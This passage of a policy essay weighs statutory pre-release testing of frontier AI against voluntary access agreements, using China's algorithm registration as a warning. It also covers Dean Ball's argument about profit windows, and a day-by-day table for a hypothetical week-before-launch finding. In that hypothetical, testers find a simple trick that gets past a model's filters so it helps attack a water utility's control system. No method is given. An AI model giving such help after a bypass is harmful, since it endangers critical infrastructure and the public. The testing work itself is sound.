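
Some critics of mandatory testing accept that governments should examine frontier models but don't trust officials with a veto. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) cites China as a warning. The Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before deployment. In Loesel's account, regulators then withheld approval until models suited "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. An American government might start by asking for proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

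This could happen, and a company with billions at stake might comply without resisting. But the Chinese government was already censoring the internet before it registered algorithms, and Chinese companies can't count on independent courts to stop it. The example is also better evidence of political control than of slower progress, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models under these rules.

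The argument about speed is more about money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a developer earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which it can recover its costs. Compulsory testing that delayed each release by a month could take up a large share of that window.

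Ball's other complaint suggests a need for a statute, whether or not he would want one. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both men dislike heavy regulation, and both were describing pressure that had no statutory limits.

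That is the best reply to Loesel, because officials can apply informal pressure without a published standard, a deadline, written reasons or a right of appeal, all of which a statute can require. The choice would be harder if companies could rely on officials to leave them alone when there is no law.

Loesel's side can still fairly answer that a statute gives officials a new power, and that a badly chosen test is harder to remove from a law than from a memorandum. Legislators could limit both dangers by making the power expire after a few years unless they renew it, and by keeping the tests out of the statute.

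### A bad result one week before launch

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. A company has announced that it will release a model in seven days. Government testers find a simple trick that gets past the model's filters, after which it gives detailed help with an attack on a water utility's control system. The testers think the result is sound but have run the test only a few times.

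No existing law fits this case well. The EU could order urgent measures, but it would need evidence of both danger and a breach of the AI Act by the company. The statute in the table is therefore hypothetical. It lets a regulator order a short hold when there are reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, and it gives the company a quick appeal to an independent tribunal.

| Day | Under an access agreement | Under the statute |
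| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The testers call the company's safety team and send their findings. | The testers send the findings to the company and the regulator together. |
| 1 | The company decides who sees the findings and whether the testers can continue. | The regulator decides whether the evidence justifies a hold. If so, it orders one of up to 14 days and gives written reasons. |
| 2–4 | Engineers try to reproduce the attack and repair the filter. | Engineers do the same work. The company also replies to the regulator, and an independent expert reads the full test records. |
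| 5–6 | The company may offer the repaired model for another test. | The testers must examine the repair. By the end of day 6 the regulator must lift, narrow or keep the hold. |
| 7 | The company launches, delays or limits the release, as it chooses. | The company launches if the regulator has lifted the hold. If not, it can appeal. |
| 12 | The testers can examine the public version, like anyone else. | The tribunal must have ruled on the appeal. |
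| 15 | No further step. | The hold expires unless the tribunal has extended it. |

Under the agreement, the chief executive decides whether to launch, perhaps after hearing from the company's safety staff and board. The only deadline is the launch date, which the company set. The company needs no right of appeal because nobody can overrule it. The testers cannot appeal the decision, and a confidentiality clause may prevent them from warning the public. They could tell a minister, but a British minister could only ask the company to wait. An American official could use export law to impose an order with no fixed end.

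Under the statute, the regulator decides whether to stop the launch, and the tribunal can reverse that decision. If the repair works, the model launches on time. If the company appeals on day 7 and wins on the last permitted day, the model launches five days late. The regulator can't delay a launch by more than eight days without the tribunal's agreement. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If Ball's profitable window lasts three months, eight days is a little under a tenth of it.

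Which approach works better depends on whether the testers are right. If the result is a false alarm, the agreement costs the company almost nothing, while the statute may cost it a week of sales. If the danger is real and the company wants to launch anyway, the statute could prevent an attack by holding the launch, while the agreement would leave the decision to the company. Seven days may not be enough to tell whether the danger is real, so legislators would have to decide who bears the risk of a mistake. They should also state that lifting a hold doesn't certify the model as safe, or the company could blame the regulator for any later harm.

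The statute could also slow communication on day 0. Testers who know that their call may stop a launch might wait until they are certain, and engineers who know that the regulator will read their replies might have a lawyer review them first. The law could let the two technical teams discuss an unconfirmed result for a day or two before notifying the regulator, but with a week left, that would use up much of the time for a repair. Requiring the company to hand over a nearly finished model at least a month before launch would help more, because the testers would then probably find the trick in time for the company to fix it.
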